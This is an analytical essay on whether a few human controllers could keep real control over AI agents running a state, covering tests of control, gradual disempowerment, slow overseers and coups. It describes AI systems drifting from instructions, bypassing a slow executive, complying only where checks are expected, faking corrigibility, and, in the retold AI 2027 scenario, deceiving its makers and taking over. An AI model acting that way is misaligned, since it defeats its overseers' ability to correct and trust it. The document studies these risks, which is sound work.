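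A system could pass the change test by obeying only in small matters, or by influencing what the controllers want. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options can gain real authority even if managers keep the right to sign off. If an agent shows a controller three of 40 tyre suppliers, her choice affects the result, but she never considers the other 37. To test the system properly, she would sometimes have to ask for something it hadn't offered.

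The reverse test depends on timing:

time to notice + time to decide + time to repair < time until the harm is permanent

Suppose an agent cancels the contract for winter tyres ten weeks before the first snow, and a new supplier needs six weeks to deliver. The controllers then have four weeks to notice and decide. A weekly report that mentioned the cancellation would reach them soon enough, but a yearly audit probably wouldn't.

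Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish oversight from control, which people exercise in advance or while a system is running. A controller who only reads a report on a missile launch the next day has oversight of the launch but no control over it. A missile strike on a city cannot be undone, so the controllers would have to prevent a wrongful launch. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency shutdown and attempts to undo an agent's actions may both fail.

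The do-without test is stricter than asking whether there is an off switch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. *Human Control* (2023) makes a similar point with a formal model. An agent could obey every shutdown order and make sure people knew when to give one, yet still avoid shutdown by becoming so indispensable that a well-informed person would have no reason to give the order.

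The payments company Klarna passed a small version of this test. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, and the company cut back on hiring. Chin and colleagues recount that when service later got worse, especially in unusual cases, Klarna started hiring people again. It could do so because plenty of people still knew how to answer customers. Controllers who had run a state without officials for 20 years might find nobody qualified to hire, though they could perhaps switch to a different company's AI.

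The change test is the best evidence of who determines an outcome now. If the outcome would be the same whatever the controllers wanted, and AI systems are choosing it, the systems have de facto autonomy in that matter. The other tests, including the do-without test, show how well the controllers could protect themselves if the systems stopped following their wishes. Being unable to do without a system doesn't by itself show that the system has power. A city can't do without electricity, for example, but the power grid doesn't decide how the city is run.

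### A shareholder, a patient and a weekly summary

A woman with 100 shares in a car company fails the change test, because the company would build the same cars whatever she wanted. The shareholders together can pass it, but only on large questions. Aghion and Tirole note that shareholders elect directors and vote on matters such as mergers, while the directors have wide powers over the rest.

Shareholders can notice trouble because public companies must by law publish their accounts. A lecture at Gresham College (2024) uses Enron, an American energy company, to show how this safeguard can fail. Enron's accounts were fraudulent, and most shareholders learned how much trouble the company was in only shortly before it went bankrupt in 2001, too late to save their money.

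Shareholders can also replace bad managers, or a buyer may take over the company and replace them. F. Ross Johnson, who ran the food and tobacco company RJR Nabisco, spent company money on himself and lost control of the business in a 1980s takeover. The owners didn't need him because other managers were available to take his place.

Much of this protection comes from outsiders, including auditors, journalists, rival buyers and managers looking for work. Absent owners often keep control of their companies, but that is only limited reassurance for the five controllers, who would have few such outsiders to rely on.

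A patient under anaesthetic fails all four tests during the operation. She can't express a new wish, notice a mistake, reverse it or leave. She has control beforehand, when she can refuse the operation or choose another surgeon. Guidance from the University of York makes a similar distinction for AI. People can assess a system before using it, but they can override it while it runs only if they have the time, knowledge and skill.

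Most people accept this loss of control during surgery because the operation lasts a few hours and has one agreed purpose, and because nurses and an anaesthetist are watching. Controllers who delegated the running of a country would give up far more control, with no set time for getting it back.

The patient's consent also means little if it rests on false information. In 2017 an English court convicted the surgeon Ian Paterson of wounding ten patients. He had performed operations they didn't need, and they had agreed because he exaggerated or invented their risk of cancer.

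Suppose that every Monday the five controllers receive a 5,000-word AI-written summary of the past week with ten recommendations for the next, and that they always approve all ten. They can read the summary in 21 minutes. In the central estimate, the agents take about 44 million irreversible actions a week, so the summary has one word for every 8,800 actions.

The controllers don't know whether they would pass the change test, because they never ask for anything different. They would notice only what the summariser included. The report might arrive in time to save the tyre contract but not to stop a missile launch. With no human staff, they probably couldn't manage without the system either. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. The controllers would be in much the same position when they read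 their report every Monday.

Another group of five might hold an identical meeting and have much more control. Its members could have written the agents' goals, chosen what the summary must measure and arranged for a rival system to write a second summary. Last month they might have ordered the agents to favour reliable suppliers over cheap ones, then checked a sample of orders and found that the agents had complied. An observer who saw only the two meetings couldn't tell which group had more control.

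People can also fail as reviewers without an AI system gaining power. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea promoted a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, in which soldiers killed pro-democracy protesters. Many people thought the promotion's slogan, allegedly produced by an AI tool, mocked the democracy movement. According to reports cited by Chin and colleagues, seven people approved the promotion in four stages, some without opening the attachments, and somebody added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. The AI tool did not control the company, which fired its chief executive after the public noticed the mistake.

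### Discretion, drift and opposition

When controllers review almost nothing the AI systems do, the systems may be using their discretion to serve the controllers, drifting in a direction nobody chose, or acting against the controllers.

Aghion and Tirole's model shows how well discretion can work. Leaving out the cost of the superior's own effort, the share of the best possible result that she can expect is

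share = *E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α*

*E* is the chance that the superior knows enough to choose for herself, *e* is the chance that the subordinate does, and *α* is the share of her best result that she would get from the subordinate's favourite option. Suppose *e* is 0.95 and *α* is 0.9. A superior who never knows enough to choose for herself then gets 85.5% of her best result. If she can choose for herself in one case in 10,600, the controllers' coverage in the central estimate, her share rises by only about 0.001 percentage points. Her result therefore depends almost entirely on the agents' competence (*e*) and alignment (*α*). If *α* were 0.2, she would get only 19%.

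An AI agent can start to drift from its instructions through changes too small to notice. Suppose a purchasing agent reduces the weight it gives to reliability by 1% each week, because cheap orders score well in the weekly summary. Each summary looks much like the last, but after a year reliability has lost 41% of its weight (0.99⁵² ≈ 0.59). Controllers who compare each week only with the week before may never object, but they would be more likely to notice the change if they compared the agent's choices with their original instructions.

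Drift can also come from systems that each do exactly what they were built to do. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same biology book. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's price, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost more than $23 million, which neither seller wanted.

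Controllers may also give up authority gradually. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that people who see an AI system perform well may begin to defer to it, creating a hierarchy that nobody formally set up. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes how a superintelligent system could gradually displace human government as it became obvious that the system performed better on more and more problems. Even if each handover were sensible, the controllers might be unhappy with the overall result.

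AI systems would be acting against the controllers if they pursued goals they knew the controllers would reject. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes such hidden agendas from ordinary alignment problems and says most current agents arguably don't have them. A delivery driver who steals parcels has a hidden agenda. A driver who saves time by leaving parcels on doorsteps, where thieves take them, may cost the company just as much, but he would probably stop if the company told him to.

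Drift may be easiest to tell apart from opposing goals after a correction. If the controllers told a drifting purchasing agent to restore the weight it gave to reliability, it would do so, though it might drift again later. An agent with opposing goals might comply only where it expected a check, so the controllers would have to examine purchases it didn't expect them to look at. Even then, a clever agent might keep its departures small enough to look like drift. A correction could also be dangerous if it warned a powerful system that the controllers were suspicious.

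The controllers might also fail the tests because another person has the power. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) starts from sociologist Max Weber's distinction between the right to give a command and the likelihood that people will obey it. It argues that an AI agent has no ambition of its own, which makes it a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. More capable systems may have ambitions of their own. But if one of the five controllers wrote the agents' objectives while the other four approved the weekly summary, the four could fail every test while their colleague passed them all.

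## Does the shortfall force the controllers to hand over power?

A controller who wrote the agents' objectives could hold power while reviewing almost none of their work. The shortfall therefore doesn't determine who is in charge on any given day, but some researchers think it would over time. They expect people who can't keep up with their AI systems to let the systems make more and more of the decisions, until nothing important depends on the people. This could happen without any system rebelling.

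### The slow chief executive

Aguirre illustrates the problem in *Control Inversion* (2025), the essay that contains his five properties of human control, with a story about the chief executive of a fast-growing company that runs fifty times faster than she does. The table shows how much time passes in the company while she does ordinary things.

| What she does | Her time | Company time |
|---|---|---|
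| Attends a meeting | 1 hour | 2 days |
| Sleeps | 8 hours | 17 days |
| Takes a weekend off | 2 days | 100 days |
| Goes on holiday | 2 weeks | almost 2 years |

Her staff mean well, but they can't wait for her. As Jack Clark of Anthropic retells the story in *Import AI 435*, they find bureaucratic ways to bypass her and gradually transfer authority to themselves so that the company can run at its own speed.

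Suppose the company makes tyres. One evening she approves a plan to buy rubber from Thailand, and while she sleeps a flood closes the port. Her staff can't leave the factory idle for 17 days, so they buy from Malaysia and tell her in the morning. She agrees, because she would have done the same. They then ask for permission to change suppliers without her, and later to change prices and products. Each request is sensible, since waiting for her delays the company by weeks. Her orders are based on a summary that was out of date before she finished reading it, so the staff start treating them as general guidance. Eventually the company would do much the same things whether or not she came to work.

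Aguirre adds that she can take in only a little of what happens, and that the company's goals may move away from hers. His ratio of 50 matches the speed of the fast agents in *AI 2027*.

Slowness alone doesn't end a person's influence, though. Alfred Nobel died in 1896, but the prize committees still follow the simple instruction in his will to reward work in five fields. They have reinterpreted a more awkward instruction, to reward work done in the preceding year, and usually reward much older work.

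Chin and colleagues wouldn't count Nobel as in control, because their definition requires the ability to set new goals. The slow chief executive can still set them, and she has lost control only if the company no longer changes course when she does so. In Aguirre's story, this is more likely for matters that depend on the latest news. For example, an instruction about which port to use might be out of date by morning, while a rule against selling unsafe tyres could last for decades of company time.

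### Kings who became figureheads

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is concerned with how much states depend on their people, as well as with speed. States have usually had to take some account of their people's wishes because they needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Governments that live on oil income need their citizens less, and often give them less say. An AI-run state would hardly need them at all. Citizens might still vote, but strikes, refusals to serve and tax revolts might no longer give rulers a reason to respect the results.

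Competition would push in the same direction. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee properly, and firms that insist on strict oversight to lose out to firms that don't. Some business writers already recommend removing human oversight. In his 2026 book *No One Works Here*, Paul Cheek, a lecturer at MIT Sloan, argues for removing people from decisions that machines can make better and faster.

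At first this process would help the controllers, because other people would lose power to them. It threatens them only if it continues to the top, and an AI-run state that doesn't need its citizens may not need its rulers either. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, compared this with the history of monarchy, in which kings who once owned everything and had absolute power ended up as figureheads. England's landowners had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution and could see the new industries growing, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Duvenaud fears that humans could become the "useless head of state" of a machine economy they don't understand, though he calls this one of the fuzzier parts of his argument.

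Kulveit's example is the British tax office. English kings have had customs collectors since the 13th century, and early kings had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. The office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer controls the rates or the revenue.

English kings lost these powers in open conflict. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was executed in 1649. James II fled in 1688 after a Dutch army landed and many of his officers deserted. The people who took power from them had money, soldiers and aims of their own. The English case shows that formal ownership doesn't guarantee control, but it looks more like a takeover by rivals than a gradual loss that nobody intended.

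The Frankish kings of the seventh and eighth centuries are a closer match. They left the government to their chief household official, the mayor of the palace. The scholar Einhard wrote that the last of these kings received ambassadors and gave them answers that others had taught or even ordered him to give. In 751 the mayor, Pepin, removed him and took the crown. Einhard may have exaggerated, because he served Pepin's family, which had good reason to make the old kings look useless. Pepin was also ambitious, whereas AI systems without ambition might leave a figurehead in place indefinitely. But they would also have less reason to ignore what the figurehead wanted.

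Duvenaud expects both the gradual and the violent versions to occur. He told 80,000 Hours, the organisation behind Wiblin's podcast, that people would probably first lose touch with what the state was doing, and that something faster, such as a coup, would follow once AI ran much of the military.

### Would loyal systems let it happen?

If AI systems did what the controllers wanted, they would presumably also keep the controllers from losing power by accident. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised this objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers could cheaply make each system follow its designers' intentions. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power from everyone else.

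Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of coups, makes the argument more fully in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Only a few dozen people lead the most powerful states and AI companies. If alignment worked, each of them could have a truthful, superhuman AI adviser to warn them that they were on track to lose power. They would then have strong reason to change course, and few other people to negotiate with. Davidson guesses that an extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times as likely as all humans losing power despite aligned AI.

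In Aguirre's story, such an adviser might warn the chief executive that her decisions would stop mattering within three weeks, and ask whether she wanted that. She could read the warning in seconds and then keep a few large decisions for herself. Her staff would respect this because they were loyal.

Davidson also argues that delegation does not have to weaken the person who delegates. An investor could let AI systems manage all his money with no oversight and become richer than if he had checked every trade. In Davidson's most extreme case, leaders wait in a bunker while their AI systems compete fiercely above ground, then come out and control whatever the systems have won. This works only if the systems still obey the leaders, who by then would have no independent way to make them obey.

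Kulveit replied that leaders have less freedom than Davidson assumes. The person nominally in charge of a state or large company often serves the institution more than it serves him. He argued that a government's AI systems would probably be loyal to the government as an institution, and that people would end up rubber-stamping the government's decisions. Systems loyal to the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist that. Davidson asked why the leaders wouldn't foresee the danger and change the systems' goals.

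Much of this disagreement is about whom the systems obey. The five controllers have final authority over their systems, which is the position Kulveit thinks a republic would fight to prevent. His argument is therefore weaker for them than for an elected president, but it would apply again if they wrote the agents' instructions carelessly. Agents ordered to protect "the security of the state" might conclude that five slow people were endangering it. That conclusion would be hard to reach if the orders were to obey five named people, though the agents would then need further instructions for when one of the five died.

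Good advice might not be enough if the controllers had rivals. Duvenaud points out that people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as has happened with world wars. He also worries that governments would keep the fully loyal AI for themselves and give the public weaker versions. That would be a serious problem for citizens but not for the controllers, who would have the best systems.

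Loyal agents would also face many questions on which the controllers had no preference. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that a superintelligent AI would be difficult to instruct sensibly, whether or not it would obey. Suppose agents found a way to double harvests that would slowly change soil chemistry over 300 years. Five controllers who had never thought about soil would have no settled view for the agents to carry out. The agents could decide for themselves, or they could explain the choice to the controllers, but how they explained it would influence the answer.

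A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that *corrigibility* would solve the problem. A corrigible system helps people correct it and tries to preserve their ability to do so, which is different from sharing their goals. An agent devoted to its owner's profits might bypass her to increase them, while a corrigible agent would consider it a failure if she lost touch with the company, even in a profitable year. The corrigible agent would probably be slower, because it would have to keep her informed. The controllers would also have to be sure that the system was corrigible, and one that only pretended to be corrigible could give them the same reassuring reports.

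### Rulers who delegated and survived

The argument that a shortfall of oversight ends in a loss of power may be too strong, because the same reasoning would wrongly predict that dictators can't keep power. A parody written in the style of an AI safety report applies it to them. Their subordinates pursue their own goals, circumstances keep changing, fear is an imprecise way to secure loyalty, and nobody can oversee a whole country. It concludes that rebellion is inevitable and that large countries should have almost no dictators. In fact, there have been many, and some ruled until they died of old age. Stalin saw only a tiny share of what his officials did, but he could still stop the mass operations of 1938 with one order.

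Delegation was still dangerous for dictators, though many found ways to survive it. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds of them, 205, fell to coups by insiders.

They survived partly because human plots are hard to organise. Suppose a general needs 20 officers to join a coup, and each has a 10% chance of reporting him instead. If the officers decide independently, the chance that nobody reports him is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the 20 are copies of one AI model and all respond in the same way, the chance is 90%. The similarity can also protect the ruler, because if one copy is loyal in a given situation, the others probably are too. A dictator with a large human staff can expect a few traitors and a few informers, whereas controllers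 who rely on copies of a single model are more likely to have only traitors or only informers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if there are only a handful of superintelligent systems, he expects them to control effectively everything, including the armies and the information people see.

Fast subordinates would also give a ruler less time to react to a plot. Human conspirators need weeks of meetings, during which somebody may reveal the plot. Agents that thought 50 times as fast as people could do 17 days' worth of planning in one night.

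Finally, AI systems could be harder to replace than human officials. In November 1938 Stalin replaced Nikolai Yezhov, who had run the secret police during the terror, with Lavrentiy Beria. The police kept working because thousands of officers knew their jobs. If the controllers switched off the model that ran their police, they would have no human officers to fall back on, and other copies of the same model might have trained its successor.

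The controllers would have some advantages that Stalin lacked. They could test a copy of a model in thousands of invented situations, keep a record of every message between agents, and go back to last year's version if this year's behaved oddly. They would need AI reviewers to read the records, and the reviewers might share the agents' blind spots. The controllers could also imitate the rivalry among Stalin's deputies by running the army on one company's model and the police on another's. Past rulers' success supports that arrangement much better than it supports handing everything to copies of one system.

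### The price of slowing down

The controllers could instead refuse to let the systems outrun them. If they reviewed every irreversible action, at five minutes each, their 600 reviews a day would set the pace for everything else:

actions allowed per day = reviews per day ÷ irreversible share = 600 ÷ 0.008 = 75,000

If each agent takes one action an hour, 75,000 actions a day is the work of about 3,100 agents. Those agents would work as many hours as about 13,000 full-time employees, while the US government has nearly 3 million employees. Of the 33 million agents in the central estimate, 99.99% would be idle.

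The controllers might let all the agents run and hold only the irreversible actions for review. This would preserve much more of the output, but five people would need 29 years to review the 6.3 million irreversible actions from a single day. Engineers could shorten the queue by making actions easier to undo, for example by delaying emails by an hour and letting either side cancel any supply contract within a month. For the controllers to finish each day's reviews that day, engineers would have to make similar changes to all but one in 10,600 of the irreversible actions.

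The economy would lose far less output if only the gravest matters had to wait for the controllers. If there were 300 a day, five-minute reviews would take only half of the controllers' time. By working in shifts, they could keep two people on duty around the clock, and most matters would wait only minutes. Even a decision about a donor heart, which surgeons prefer to transplant within about four hours, could usually wait that long. Slowing down could therefore sacrifice almost all of the economy's output or almost none, depending on how many matters the controllers insist on seeing. Reviewing only 300 a day relies on AI systems finding the right ones and on five minutes being enough to recognise a bad decision.

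Rationing output can also fail if the limit applies to each person or agent instead of the total. A website that receives more scientific papers than its volunteers can check might limit each person to two papers a month, but the total can still grow if more people submit papers. Controllers who limited each agent to one irreversible action a week would have the same problem when somebody added more agents. They would need a limit on the total and a rule for deciding which actions to allow.

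Rulers could accept a slower system if they had no strong rivals and few emergencies. From the 1630s, the Tokugawa rulers of Japan banned their subjects from travelling abroad and restricted European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki, partly to keep firmer control at home. They gave up some trade and technology, and for two centuries no foreign power did them serious harm as a result. Then American steam warships arrived in 1853, and the regime fell within 15 years.

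Careful review would set the controllers back further each year if they had a fast-growing rival. Suppose it holds their country's growth to 3% a year while a rival that reviews nothing grows by 30%. The careful country could start with an economy ten times as large and still lose its lead in about ten years. The controllers could try to agree with the rival that both would go slowly. Davidson thinks this would be fairly easy, because few parties would have to agree, they would deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. Kokotajlo also hopes for an international agreement, enforced by checks on computer hardware, but he puts the chance of the better future he has in mind at only 25% to 30%.

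In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre gives another reason not to race. He argues that whoever built superintelligence first would not control it for long, so the race would only determine who released an uncontrollable power. If he is right, rulers who gave up oversight to stay ahead would not keep any power they gained. He thinks controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers extended its abilities gradually and proved mathematically that each system met its specification, but this would require reversing almost everything about current practice.

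Some emergencies don't leave time for a review even when there is no race. The Phalanx gun on many warships can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically, because a crew might react too late. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. He remained president and could withdraw the authority, which he had given to only a few officers for narrow circumstances. But an AI-run state under constant cyberattack might need to give its systems similar authority every day.

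### A committee of ten

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a small group has to choose between speed and control. In October 2027 the public learns from a leak that Agent-4, the newest model of the fictional company OpenBrain, may be working against its makers. The US government and the company set up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The evidence against Agent-4 is worrying but inconclusive, and a Chinese project is only about two months behind. The scenario then splits into two endings, each beginning with a six-to-four vote.

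In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Quick retraining makes the warning signs disappear but leaves its goals unchanged, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. The committee keeps meeting, but people give Agent-5 more and more autonomy because it is so useful and persuasive, and in 2030 the AI systems kill nearly everyone.

In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who catch it lying. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. The president makes up for the lost time by giving the company most of its American competitors' computing power. The new systems obey the committee, and "AI 2027" suggests that its members could then have used them to end democracy and hold power indefinitely.

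The members have the same amount of time to read in both endings. The scenario assumes that whether they keep control depends on alignment and on whether they slow down while they still can. By its own account, the ending with the slowdown makes optimistic assumptions about the technical work. The scenario is an informed guess, so it can't show that ten people could keep such control, but it evidently assumes that the shortfall alone wouldn't weaken it. In the AI Futures Project's later story about a chief executive, a similar committee loses power because the AI is loyal to only one of its members.

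### When each side is right

Whether the shortfall forces the controllers to hand over power depends mainly on how reliably the AI systems follow the controllers' wishes and whether a rival would overtake the controllers if they slowed down.

| | No close rival | Close rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Systems reliably follow the controllers' wishes** | The controllers can keep the gravest decisions for themselves and delegate the rest. | They must delegate nearly everything, but can still change the goals. |
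| **Systems don't reliably follow them** | Slowing down can preserve their power if they start before they depend on the systems. | They must delegate to systems that may ignore them, and are likely to lose power. |

Kulveit and Aguirre are most clearly right when the controllers have unreliable systems and a close rival, and Davidson is most clearly right when they have reliable systems and no close rival. They would probably still disagree about controllers who had reliable systems and a close rival. Such controllers might get most of what they asked for while making almost none of the decisions. Aguirre would say that they had lost meaningful control, because they could no longer understand what the systems did or risk shutting them down. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, and that refusing to could be a grave mistake.

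The controllers might also be wrong about how reliable their systems were. If they believed the systems were loyal, they would see little reason to accept a slowdown. If they were mistaken, they might find out only after they had come to depend on the systems. Switching the systems off in one province for a week as a test would do little harm in the first year. Twenty years later, it might leave the province without food, and a rival might take advantage of the shutdown.
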